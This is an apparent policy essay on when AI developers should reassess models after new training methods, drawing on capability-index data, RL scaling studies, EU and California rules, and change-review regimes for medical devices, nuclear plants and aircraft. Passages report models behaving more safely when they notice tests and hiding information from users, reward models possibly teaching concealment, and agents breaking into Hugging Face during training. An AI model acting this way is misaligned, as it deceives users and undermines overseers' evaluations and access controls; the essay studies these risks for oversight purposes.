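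In the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, the record rose from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, in four steps of at most 1.2 points each. OpenAI then released o1-preview, at 135.8, and the smaller o1-mini, at 136.6, on the same day in September 2024. The full o1 followed in December at 142.7. The September and December steps, of 6.6 and 6.0 points, are the two largest in the series. The next largest, 3.2 points, came with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

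The two steps add up to 12.7 points in six months, which would be nearly a sixfold increase in the time horizon if 5 points still meant a doubling. However, OpenAI presented o1-preview as an early version of o1, so a method trigger would probably have required one reassessment before both releases and none between them. The second step was almost as large as the first and may have come mostly from more training with the same method.

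Each developer's own models matter more for reassessment than the industry record does. The same data show what happened when several companies first released a reasoning model.

| Company | Best earlier model | First reasoning model | Gain | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | o1-mini, 136.6 | 7.6 | 37 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
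| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.8 | 7.5 | 125 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024), 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 136.2 | 1.0 | 41 |

Three of the four gained about 7 points, and DeepSeek did so in less than a month. Its gain may understate the effect, because DeepSeek had already trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model. Google DeepMind, the exception, gained only 1 point from its first attempt at reasoning training, then another 8.4 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro ten weeks later. A reassessment prompted by that first attempt could have been reassuring just before the larger improvement.

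GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 137.6, about 8 points above the last version of GPT-4o. The full o1 had scored 13 points above that same version, though Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 with more compute than o1. OpenAI surely changed other things between these models, but this rough comparison suggests that a new training method can raise capability more than a much larger pretraining run.

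The index has several limits as evidence:

- It records release dates, and a company may have had a model for months before releasing it. The capability jumped when OpenAI trained o1, which is the date that matters for a reassessment.
- Epoch re-estimates all the scores together as results arrive. In an earlier edition of Epoch's table, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and fell short of the record. By September it had 162.5 and held it.
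- The margins of error are wide compared with most steps. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so the 6.6-point step could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 points.
- Reasoning models usually take the tests with a large thinking budget, so the scores combine the effects of training and inference compute.

The timing also leaves some doubt about the cause. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the pace of improvement rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out, though it said the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models. Epoch later fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, which gave 14 points a year for the first group and 6 for the second. This split assumes that reasoning is the relevant difference, so better data or larger budgets could still be part of the explanation.

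Most of the growth since then has come in smaller steps. Between o1 and June 2026, the record rose 19.8 points over eleven releases, an average of 1.8 per release. Individual companies still made larger jumps. Google DeepMind gained 7.2 points between its June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro that November, and Anthropic gained 5.0 in ten weeks between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Epoch's table doesn't record how the companies trained these models, so the gains could reflect new methods, better versions of old ones or more compute. A developer that reassessed its models only when the training method changed would need to know which of these was responsible.

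### New ability, or ability the model already had

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that R1-Zero's pretrained model, V3-Base, already had "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that RL with hard questions and reliable checking unlocked it. V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it could produce plausible solutions some of the time. RL made the good ones more common.

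Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and RL-trained versions of them many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

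*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*.

A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises its success rate to 60%, its first-attempt score becomes 30 times higher, but its score over 256 attempts hardly changes.

The researchers found roughly this. RL-trained models did better with one attempt or a few. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and often overtook them, which means RL had made some solvable problems harder to solve. The pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The researchers also read some of the base models' solutions to hard mathematics problems to check that lucky guesses did not explain the result. They concluded that current RL methods mostly help a model find solutions already within its range. Distillation, which fine-tunes a model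 on the outputs of a stronger one, could extend that range.

Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. They trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and scientific questions as well as mathematics and code. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it had. It improved most on tasks where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the original was already strong, the range of problems the model could solve did not grow and sometimes shrank.

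The two results are compatible. A short run on familiar problems seems mainly to make existing solutions more reliable, while a long run on unfamiliar problems can add something new. But ProRL used one small model that had already learned from R1's outputs, so it is limited evidence about frontier models.

For dangerous-capability tests, the dispute matters less than it seems to. A user who wants working instructions for something harmful usually can't check hundreds of candidate answers, especially if each check requires a laboratory experiment. Raising the success rate from 2% to 60% could matter a great deal to that person, even if the base model already had the ability. But someone looking for a software flaw can use a program to test every candidate quickly, so the base model may already have been dangerous in that user's hands.

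The best remedy depends on how this dispute is resolved. If RL mostly brings out existing ability, testers could find much of it in advance by giving the base model many attempts or fine-tuning it lightly before the assessment. Better elicitation would then partly replace reassessments triggered by a change of method. If RL creates new abilities, even thorough testing of the old model would not reveal them, and the developer has to test again after training.

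### More RL with the same recipe

The case for a method trigger also assumes that a developer can predict the effect of more training by the same method reasonably well. There is good evidence for this within RL. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance rises with RL compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve,

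*R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)*,

where *R₀* is the score before RL, *R_max* is the ceiling, *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* determines how steeply the score rises. With a stable recipe, they could fit the curve to the early part of a run and predict the rest. They tested this on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

In a made-up example, the starting score is 20%, the ceiling is 60%, the midpoint is 10,000 GPU-hours and *B* = 1. The score is 28% after 2,500 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 52% after 40,000 and about 58% after 160,000. Each step is a fourfold increase in RL compute, but the first two add 12 points each and the third adds about 6. If the base model took as much compute to train as DeepSeek's, going from 2,500 to 10,000 GPU-hours would raise total training compute by only 0.3%. A developer using compute intervals would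 have to count RL compute separately from pretraining for this increase to trigger a reassessment.

Changing the recipe can make the old forecast useless. The researchers found that some choices altered the ceiling, while many others mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. This fits the reasoning behind a method trigger well, since a developer can forecast within a recipe but needs new measurements after a change that moves the ceiling. But the researchers learned which choices mattered by running the experiments, and a developer could not have sorted them reliably in advance by how novel they looked.

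The predictions were also for held-out problems similar to those in training. Even if performance improves smoothly in mathematics, it may not do so in laboratory planning or hacking, where a model may need to combine several skills to succeed at all.

### Changes in behaviour

RL can make an old assessment less reliable without making the model more skilled. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to measure evaluation awareness, or how often a model's written reasoning showed that it thought it was being tested. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one RL run.

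This matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The researchers found evidence of this for covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. When they changed the model's reasoning to make it more aware that it was being tested, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. A model may therefore look safer after RL because it has become better at noticing tests.

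The figure covers a single run and counts only the suspicions the model wrote down. It also provides little evidence about dangerous skills, because a model that recognises a test of its biological knowledge may still answer as well as it can. But it gives developers a reason to repeat tests of *behaviour* after large amounts of RL, even if benchmark scores have barely changed. Since the model's awareness of being tested rose gradually during the run, a check at the start of a new method would have missed most of the change.

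### Distillation, agentic environments and new modalities

RL with checkable answers has the best evidence of any proposed trigger, and distillation has some as well. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's outputs, and they reasoned better than the ordinary chat versions of the same models. The fine-tuning was conventional and used no RL. The change was in the source of the examples, so a trigger would have to cover training on a stronger model's outputs to include this case.

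The evidence for agentic environments is much less clear. DeepSeek used little RL on software engineering when training R1, because checking each attempt took too long, and reported no huge improvement over V3 on those tasks. R1 also couldn't use a search engine or a calculator. If RL mostly improves the kinds of task a model trains on, RL in a terminal or a browser could bring further gains, but the DeepSeek results do not show how large they would be.

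The index shows no obvious jump as companies adopted agentic training during 2025 and the first half of 2026. After o1, no release in that period raised the record by much more than 3 points. GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI built for long coding tasks, raised it by 1.2. Companies may have introduced agentic training gradually. If so, the gains would be spread over many releases, and a reassessment triggered by the first small run would catch little of them.

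The index is also poorly suited to this question. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field, and it maintains a separate cyber index with many tests that the general one lacks. A model could become much better at breaking into networks while its general score hardly changed. The lack of a step in the index is therefore evidence against a sudden rise in *general* capability, but only weak evidence about the abilities that safety policies focus on most.

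The evidence is weakest for new modalities. GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained on text, images and sound, raised the record by only 1.2 points, though an index made up mostly of text tests would miss much of what the sound added. Epoch's comparison of reasoning models includes a few visual tasks. Reasoning models did notably better on one visual test but barely improved at guessing where a photograph was taken. These results show how reasoning training carries over to images, but they don't measure the effect of adding images to a model that had none. Measuring that effect would require the same design as the R1-Zero comparison, with one base model tested on the same dangerous-capability tasks before and after the new modality is added. None of the studies above used that design.

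## What would count as a new training method

The published evidence is strong for RL with checkable answers, weaker for distillation and almost absent for new modalities. A developer that wants to reassess its models when the training method changes must decide which changes count before it has any evidence about its next run. If it counts only the proven cases, it may be prepared only for another change like the one in 2024.

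A developer also has to decide what to compare each training run with. Most runs closely resemble the one before, so a developer that compares only consecutive runs could change its whole method over a year without ever recording a change. Comparing each run with the training of the last fully assessed model would capture the accumulated differences.

### The candidate changes

The clearest candidate is a new learning signal, which is whatever the training software uses to determine how to adjust the weights. For example, DeepSeek trained its base model to predict text, then trained it into R1-Zero using automatic checks of its answers. A change of grader is a borderline case. Suppose a developer that used a program to check mathematical answers now uses another AI model to grade research plans. Both are RL, but the new grader extends RL to subjects where no program can check the answer,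 so the change probably should count.

A change of signal is harder to classify when its purpose is safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on reward models, which score a model's behaviour during RL, to make them better at detecting and discouraging unsafe behaviour. Such a change might not affect the results of tests for dangerous skills, but it could change the results of behavioural tests, possibly only because the model has learned to hide what the reward model penalises.

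A large rise in RL's share of training compute is, strictly, more of the same method. The argument for counting it as a new method is that RL may contribute much more to a model's abilities when it takes half of the compute than when it takes 4%. But the share can also rise because pretraining shrinks. A developer that uses 100 units of compute on RL after 1,000 units on pretraining has an RL-to-pretraining ratio of 10%. If it finds a way to pretrain an equally good base model with 400 units, the ratio rises to 25%, even though the RL has not changed.

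A new modality is easy to recognise when a text model first learns to accept images or produce sound, but harder to recognise when a model learns to do more with a modality it already has. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later o3 both accepted images, but o3 could also crop and transform an image while reasoning about it, according to OpenAI's system card. A rule that refers to "a new input or output modality" would not cover this added ability.

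Training a model to act through tools could also count as a new method. The same system card lists web browsing and running Python code among o3's tools. A developer can also give a finished model a tool without training it further. That changes what the model can do but not how it learns, so it would need a separate check on tool access rather than a rule about training. A more common difficulty is probably deciding whether adding environments of a familiar kind counts as a new method. For example, a developer may train a model to repair software in a thousand code repositories and then add fifty more. Few people would call that a new method unless the added repositories taught the model to attack software instead of repairing it.

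A large increase in task length can matter even when the signal and the tools stay the same. The EU's voluntary code, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, lists long-horizon planning as a possible source of large-scale risk. But length tends to increase gradually. If the typical training task grows by 10% a week, no single week looks like a change, yet tasks are more than four times as long after 15 weeks. It also matters how length is measured, since DeepSeek's doubling of R1-Zero's token limit allowed longer attempts at the same problems.

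The last candidate is learning after deployment. Developers normally fix a model's weights before release and improve it by releasing new versions. If a model's weights instead kept changing as people used it, there would be no separate training run to assess beforehand. The developer could count the start of such learning as a change of method, but would need to schedule later assessments at a fixed interval. Memory is a borderline case, because a model that saves notes and reads them in later conversations can seem to its user to be learning, although its weights stay the same.

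Customers can also train a released model further. The EU guidance that METR reproduces counts later development as part of the same model's lifecycle only if the provider, or someone acting on the provider's behalf, does it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, is less clear on this point, according to the newsletter Out of Control's *More on SB 53*.

### Lists

A developer could list the changes that require a reassessment. Engineers can check a planned run against the list in minutes, and two people will usually reach the same answer. But its writers can include only the changes they have thought of.

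California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, shows how quickly a list can become outdated. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill's definition of a "post-training modification" listed fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards and integration with other software as examples. OpenAI released o1-preview the same month as the veto, and its main advance, large-scale RL on reasoning, fits the list only if fine-tuning includes RL. The bill would still have covered it because the definition began with modifying a model's capabilities "by any means", a phrase so broad that it covers almost everything.

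METR's older template for company policies, which it based on the third draft of the EU code, had a similar problem. It listed possible points for assessment during development, including one before "reinforcement learning from human feedback", in which people rate a model's answers. That was the familiar form of RL when chatbots first became popular. R1-Zero learned from automatic checks, so a company that copied this item word for word would not have had to assess R1-Zero before that training. The template also advised companies to pick one or two items from the list. The two it recommended, each doubling of effective compute and the point before a model runs significant internal operations, don't depend on the training method.

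The EU's drafters instead made their list more general. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* quotes an earlier draft that suggested assessments at every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute, and during or after phases of fine-tuning or RL. The final code lists only general factors, such as "development stages", and doesn't name any technique. That wording should last longer, but it requires less, because a developer could try to justify trigger points based entirely on the calendar.

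### "Material change" and similar standards

A standard describes the kind of change that matters and leaves someone to judge each case. OpenAI used one in its 2023 framework when it promised evaluations at every "major algorithmic breakthrough". It also promised them whenever effective compute more than doubled, which suggests that the breakthrough promise was for advances that effective compute would not measure. The wording is narrow, because new data, environments and modalities are not obviously algorithmic. People also tend to recognise a breakthrough by its results, which a developer does not have before the run. Before R1-Zero, a cautious engineer might reasonably have called RL with checkable answers an ordinary experiment, because it used well-known ideas.

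The older METR template has a section called "Reassessment for material changes", which sounds like a method trigger. It requires a partial or complete reassessment after any of these changes:

- other AI systems integrate the model in a materially different way
- people use the model in ways that earlier assessments did not consider
- the system's architecture changes in a way that could affect the model's behaviour or capabilities
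- the environment in which the model runs changes in a way that could affect safety or security

None of these concerns training, unless "system architecture" includes the model's own design. The November 2025 version drops the heading. METR now suggests a full assessment whenever a model's capabilities, its tendencies or what it has access to have changed materially or will do so. It adds that lighter tests may reveal the changes in capability.

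That wording follows the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which requires a developer to justify in a model report why the model's risks are acceptable. If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds, it must carry out a full assessment and update the report. One example of such grounds is that the model's capabilities "have changed or will change materially, such as through further post-training". The code also lists more tools and more inference compute as possible causes of such a change. The developer must finish the assessment and the update before it releases a version that it has deliberately changed.

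The words "will change" allow the rule to apply before a run starts, which is the main advantage of a method trigger. But the rule still depends on a change in capability, and post-training is one possible cause. A developer that expects a new form of RL to add little has no duty to assess the model before the run, so the developers that most underestimate the gains from new methods would test least.

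Another part of the code requires a company to review its whole safety framework if "how the Signatories develop models will change materially" and it can reasonably foresee unacceptable risk as a result. This is the closest the code comes to a trigger based on training method, but it leads to a review of the company's procedures, not a test of the model. The condition is also very demanding, and a company that could already foresee unacceptable risk would have little need for a trigger to prompt a review.

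A less obvious provision may be more useful. The model report has to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, and the code treats any of them occurring as grounds for an update. A company could therefore create a method trigger under the existing code by including "we start RL in a new class of environment" in its list. The same report must describe the techniques the company intends to use on the model over the next six months, so its writers should already have the relevant plans.

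Companies can also interpret the standard narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps further post-training as an example of a reason to update the report, but leaves out additional tools and inference compute. The code says developers *will* run light evaluations at their trigger points, while OpenAI says it *may* do so "from time to time". OpenAI's two possible trigger points are the release of an updated model and any reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. A new method used only inside the company would have to qualify under the second.

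SB 53 uses yet another phrase, requiring a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". California had already used similar wording in a law on documenting training data, described on the bill's CalMatters page. Such wording appeals to legislators because they don't have to amend the law whenever the technology changes. But the duty depends on deployment, so a company can train a model in a completely new way and study it privately without publishing this report. The periodic summaries of risks from internal use that large developers submit to a state office partly fill this gap.

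### Numbers

An auditor with access to the records can check a number, which makes it attractive for a rule about RL. The obvious one is

*s = C_RL ÷ C_pre*,

where *C_RL* is the compute used for RL and *C_pre* the compute used for pretraining. For R1-Zero, *s* was about 3.6% in chip-hours but at most 1.4% in tokens. With a limit of 2%, a reassessment would have been due under the first measure and not under the second. The rule would therefore have to specify a unit, and also say whether failed and repeated runs count.

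Even a well-defined ratio measures only the amount of RL. If a developer replaced half of its mathematics problems with hacking exercises and kept the same budget, *s* would not change. Distillation and adding a new modality may involve no RL.

SB 53 also counts RL, but to determine which models it covers. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning, RL and other material modifications. Suppose pretraining took 9.8 × 10^25 operations and RL adds 4%. The total is then about 1.02 × 10^26, so a small RL run has brought the model under the law. If pretraining alone had passed the limit, the model would already be covered and further RL would not change that. A covered model needs a new report when it is "substantially modified", regardless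 of this threshold.

### A rule that combines a category with a capability level

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI adopted a rule requiring automated monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. The company had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, mainly frontier RL runs and the internal use of frontier models, so some training with tools went unmonitored. Staff can apply the current rule without deciding whether a run is new or significant, because it depends only on whether the run is RL or an evaluation, whether it involves tools, and how capable the model is.

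The company can also tighten the rule as models improve. On 7 August it determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and then extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, including outside training and evaluation.

This rule would need changes before it could be used to decide when to reassess a model. Monitoring can run continuously, using what OpenAI estimates is roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, but a full assessment takes weeks of expert work. Monitoring is also meant to detect bad conduct, such as unauthorised access, and a model can become more dangerous without doing anything wrong in training. The rule's categories also have gaps: it would not have covered R1-Zero, however capable the model was, because its training did not involve tools.

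Capability level is still worth adopting as a criterion. A model far below every dangerous threshold can go through several new training methods with little risk, so exempting such models would avoid a lot of unnecessary testing.

### A sample clause

The following clause, written for illustration, is mostly a list, with two numbers and a backstop interval:

> Before each training run, the developer will compare the run with the training of the last model it fully assessed in the same line. It will reassess the model if the new run differs from the earlier training in any of these ways:
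>
> 1. it adjusts the weights using a different kind of learning signal
> 2. it teaches the model to accept or produce another modality
> 3. it teaches the model to act through another class of tool, such as a terminal, a web browser, a graphical desktop or laboratory equipment
> 4. its tasks have a median length, in model actions, more than four times that of the earlier tasks
> 5. it updates a deployed model's weights from its use
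>
> A run is exempt if it uses less than 0.1% of the model's pretraining compute and the developer will not deploy the result. The developer will reassess the model after six months in any case.

The exemption lets researchers try out ideas. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, it would allow runs of about 2,800 chip-hours.

The table applies the clause to five cases, with two purely numerical rules for comparison. The RL rule requires a reassessment when RL compute passes 2% of pretraining compute, and again each time RL compute quadruples. The figures in brackets use the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero.

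| Case | Sample clause | RL rule | 4x total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large-scale RL on a base model | Due | Due (3.6%) | Not due (1.04x) |
| Image input added | Due | Not due | Not due, unless the image training is enormous |
| Same RL recipe run ten times longer | Not due | Due (36%) | Not due (1.36x) |
| New set of computer-use environments | Due only if desktop control is new to the model | Due only if RL compute rises fourfold | Not due |
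| Distillation from a stronger model | Not due | Not due | Not due |

The clause works well for the first large RL run, as expected, since anyone drafting it now knows about R1-Zero. It works less well for later runs. Google DeepMind's first reasoning model brought only a small gain, and the larger one came later with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clause would have required a reassessment for the first model, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro only if its training had also introduced something else on the list.

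Adding image input is the change most likely to trigger a reassessment that finds no new danger. A text model that learns to read charts may be no better at planning an attack, and the developer would have spent weeks finding that out. The clause applies equally to a model that learns to diagnose a failed laboratory procedure from a photograph, which might help a novice a good deal. Under SB 53, the change would draw attention only if the developer judged it a substantial modification. Even then, according to Regulatory Oversight, the transparency report has to state the model's *output* modalities, so a new form of input might not appear under that heading.

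The clause doesn't apply when the developer runs the same recipe ten times longer, because the method is unchanged. How much this matters depends on how far training has already gone. On the made-up S-shaped curve from the discussion of RL scaling, going from 2,500 to 25,000 GPU-hours raises the score from 28% to about 49%, so missing a reassessment would be serious. Going from 160,000 to 1.6 million GPU-hours raises it by only about 2 points, so missing one would be almost harmless.

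A sixth item could require a reassessment whenever total RL compute has grown fourfold since the last one. This is a compute interval that counts RL separately from pretraining, and it would be more honest to call it that. It still seems worth having, because a tenfold increase in RL compute can barely change the total when pretraining accounts for most of it.

The computer-use case depends on how finely the developer divides its tools into classes. If the model has never controlled a graphical desktop, item 3 requires a reassessment. If it has, the developer can add any number of desktop environments without a reassessment, including ones that teach the model to administer a company's network. That would be a serious gap, because the skills of network administration are close to those an intruder needs. The drafters could make each application its own class, but then adding a spreadsheet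 program would require a reassessment. Defining classes by the skill they teach would be better in principle, but it would require the kind of judgement that the list was supposed to remove.

Distillation falls outside the clause because the student model learns from example answers, which is an old kind of signal. This may not matter if the developer has already assessed the stronger model. The EU code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has been through the full process. Under the conditions in *AI Act Documents*, the Future of Life Institute copy, the new model must score no higher than the assessed model on light benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no differences, including in its safeguards, that would materially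 increase the risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as an example. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and gives the two smaller models similar safeguards, most of its work will go into Opus.

But the stronger model may belong to another company, or be an internal model that nobody has fully assessed. The student model could then gain a dangerous skill without anyone testing either model. A better clause would require reassessment when a developer trains on the outputs of a model more capable than the last one it assessed, unless the developer has also fully assessed the stronger model.

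### What each mistake costs

An unnecessary reassessment takes up staff time and may delay a release. Reassessments also seem to be getting more demanding. Inference Magazine argues that bringing out a model's full capabilities used to take little time or compute, and that this period is ending. A developer that misses a change in training method, on the other hand, keeps relying on an old result. With a six-month backstop, this can last up to six months, or three on average if the change comes at a random point in the interval. The EU code's pre-release assessment would shorten that time for a new version that the developer puts on the market, but not for one that it keeps for its own researchers.

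A developer can weigh the two by asking whether

*p × H > c*,

where *p* is the chance that the run carries the model past a dangerous threshold without anyone noticing before the next scheduled test, *H* is the expected harm if that happens, and *c* is the cost of a reassessment. Nobody can measure *p* or *H* well. The inequality is still useful, because it shows that novelty matters only through its effect on *p*. For a weak model, *p* may be close to zero even if the method is completely new. For a model just below a threshold, a modest change of recipe could be enough to justify testing.

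Suppose a company carries out 50 training runs a year on models it has already assessed, and 3 of them produce an important jump in capability. A narrow definition of a new method covers 6 runs, including 2 of those 3, while a broad definition covers 40, including all 3. If each assessment takes a team two weeks, the narrow definition requires 12 weeks of work a year and the broad one 80. The extra 68 weeks would catch one more jump. That might be worthwhile for a model near a threshold, but one team could not do 80 weeks of work in a year.

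A trigger that applies every week is even worse. With the same team, 26 assessments would fall due in six months and only 13 would be complete. The remaining results would arrive after the company had moved on to newer models. The trigger would also amount to a very expensive weekly schedule, because it would no longer separate the runs that deserve attention from the others.

Staff would probably cope by granting exemptions or by cutting the tests down to what fits in a week. Anthropic's old three-month limit caused a milder version of this problem. A loosely defined method trigger can cause the same problem even without a fixed date.

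Developers are likely to notice when they run an unnecessary assessment, because it costs money and annoys the people waiting to release the model. They may not notice a missed change in training method unless something goes wrong, and much of the harm would then fall on people outside the company. A company that adjusts its definition of a new training method in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it narrower, even if nobody intends to avoid testing.

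## How other industries decide when a change needs a new review

Companies modify medical devices, nuclear plants and aircraft that a regulator has already approved. Nobody could review every modification in full, so each industry has a rule for deciding which ones need a new review. The US rules have been in use for decades, and they show how the choice works when the company making the change also pays for the review.

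### Medical devices

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under the regulation, which MedCity News quotes, the maker needs a new 510(k) if it later makes a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change in design, material or energy source. A major change in what the device is for also requires one. Because the rule covers changes that "could" have a significant effect, the maker can't wait to measure the effect before deciding whether to submit.

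The maker of a medical device classifies its own changes. The FDA issued guidance in 1997 to clarify the terms "significant" and "major", and the 2017 replacement is 77 pages long, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The 2017 edition of *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* has a main flowchart and separate ones for labelling, technology and performance, materials, and diagnostic tests. The maker follows the relevant flowchart for each type of change, which leads to either a new submission or a written record of why none is needed.

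A companion FDA guide covers software. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that under the draft version, a security fix that affects nothing else would usually need no submission, and neither would a change that only returns the device to its cleared specification. A submission would probably be necessary if the change could create or alter a hazardous situation, required a new measure to control risk, or affected how the device works clinically.

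Device makers must review, approve and document changes even when they don't submit them to the FDA, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. In the 1997 edition of its guidance, the FDA also told makers to keep their reasoning with the records that validate the change. An FDA inspector may not read that file until years later, if ever. A maker that wrongly decides against a submission risks a recall and civil or criminal prosecution. The FDA does not appear to publish a count of such mistakes.

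This procedure is awkward for AI-enabled devices, whose makers may want to retrain the software regularly. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets them agree some changes in advance. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts of such a plan:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them
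- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's marketing application. Once it has authorised the plan, the maker can release the updates the plan covers without a new application for each one, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software every three months on scans from more hospitals, as long as each new version detects at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than the previous version. Changing the software to find tumours too would fall outside the plan.

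### Nuclear plants

The operator of a US nuclear plant keeps a safety analysis report, which describes the plant's equipment and procedures and analyses possible accidents. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 determines when the operator can depart from that description without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to amend its licence. The current text is in *Changes, tests, and experiments* on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

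The operator again makes the first decision. NRC staff guidance divides the work into applicability, screening and evaluation. The operator checks whether a more specific regulation already governs the change, then screens the change by asking whether it affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. Only changes that affect one of these, such as replacing a safety pump with a slower one, go on to evaluation.

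In the evaluation, the operator applies eight tests. It needs a licence amendment before going ahead if the change would do any of the following (some of the eight are combined here):

- increase the frequency or the consequences of an accident already in the report by more than a minimal amount
- increase the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in safety equipment by more than a minimal amount
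- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the method of analysis that the report relies on

The "minimal" wording dates from a revision in the late 1990s. Under the older rule, operators needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". The staff proposed dropping that term and allowing minimal increases (NRC, 1999). An increase in consequences would count as minimal if it used no more than 10% of the gap between the plant's calculated value and the regulatory guideline. Where the staff's review plan set a stricter limit, that limit would apply. The staff and the industry agreed on the 10% figure, but a letter in the NRC's records contains an objection that it lacked sufficient justification.

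The figure also allows a slow drift. The rule treats earlier changes as part of the report, so each new change starts from the plant as it now stands. If the original gap is *M* and every change uses its full allowance, the gap after *n* changes is

*M × 0.9ⁿ*.

Seven such changes use up more than half of the original gap, even though each one is minimal. The stricter limit might stop this sooner. An AI developer that compared only consecutive training runs would have the same problem, and would have no fixed guideline value for measuring how much room remained.

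The rules for keeping records are stricter than the rules for classifying changes. The operator must write an evaluation of every change it makes without an amendment, explaining why the change didn't need one. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and records of changed procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarises its evaluation. Inspection guidance from the NRC (2001) directs inspectors to these evaluations, so they can check the operator's reasoning as well as the change.

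The rule's definition of a change excludes modifications that don't affect a design function, so its text doesn't require a written evaluation of those the operator screens out. An error in screening could therefore be harder to detect than one in the evaluation. As with devices, public totals of misclassified changes are hard to find, so it is difficult to judge how well operators apply the eight tests.

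The tests are also becoming more flexible. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, since June 2026 the NRC has accepted an industry method based on risk information as an alternative to the 50.59 criteria.

### Aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, the government's approval of a design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened its rules for modified designs in 2000 because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new aircraft and more with multiple changes to approved designs, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. The resulting changed product rule determines how much of a modified aircraft must meet current safety standards instead of older ones.

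The FAA formally classifies the change as "substantial", "significant" or "not significant". A substantial change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost everything again, so the manufacturer needs a new type certificate. The whole aircraft must then meet current standards, according to the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Final Report* (2024), written mainly by industry experts at the FAA's request. If the change is smaller but still significant, current standards apply to the change and the areas it affects. If it is not significant, the manufacturer may use earlier versions of the standards.

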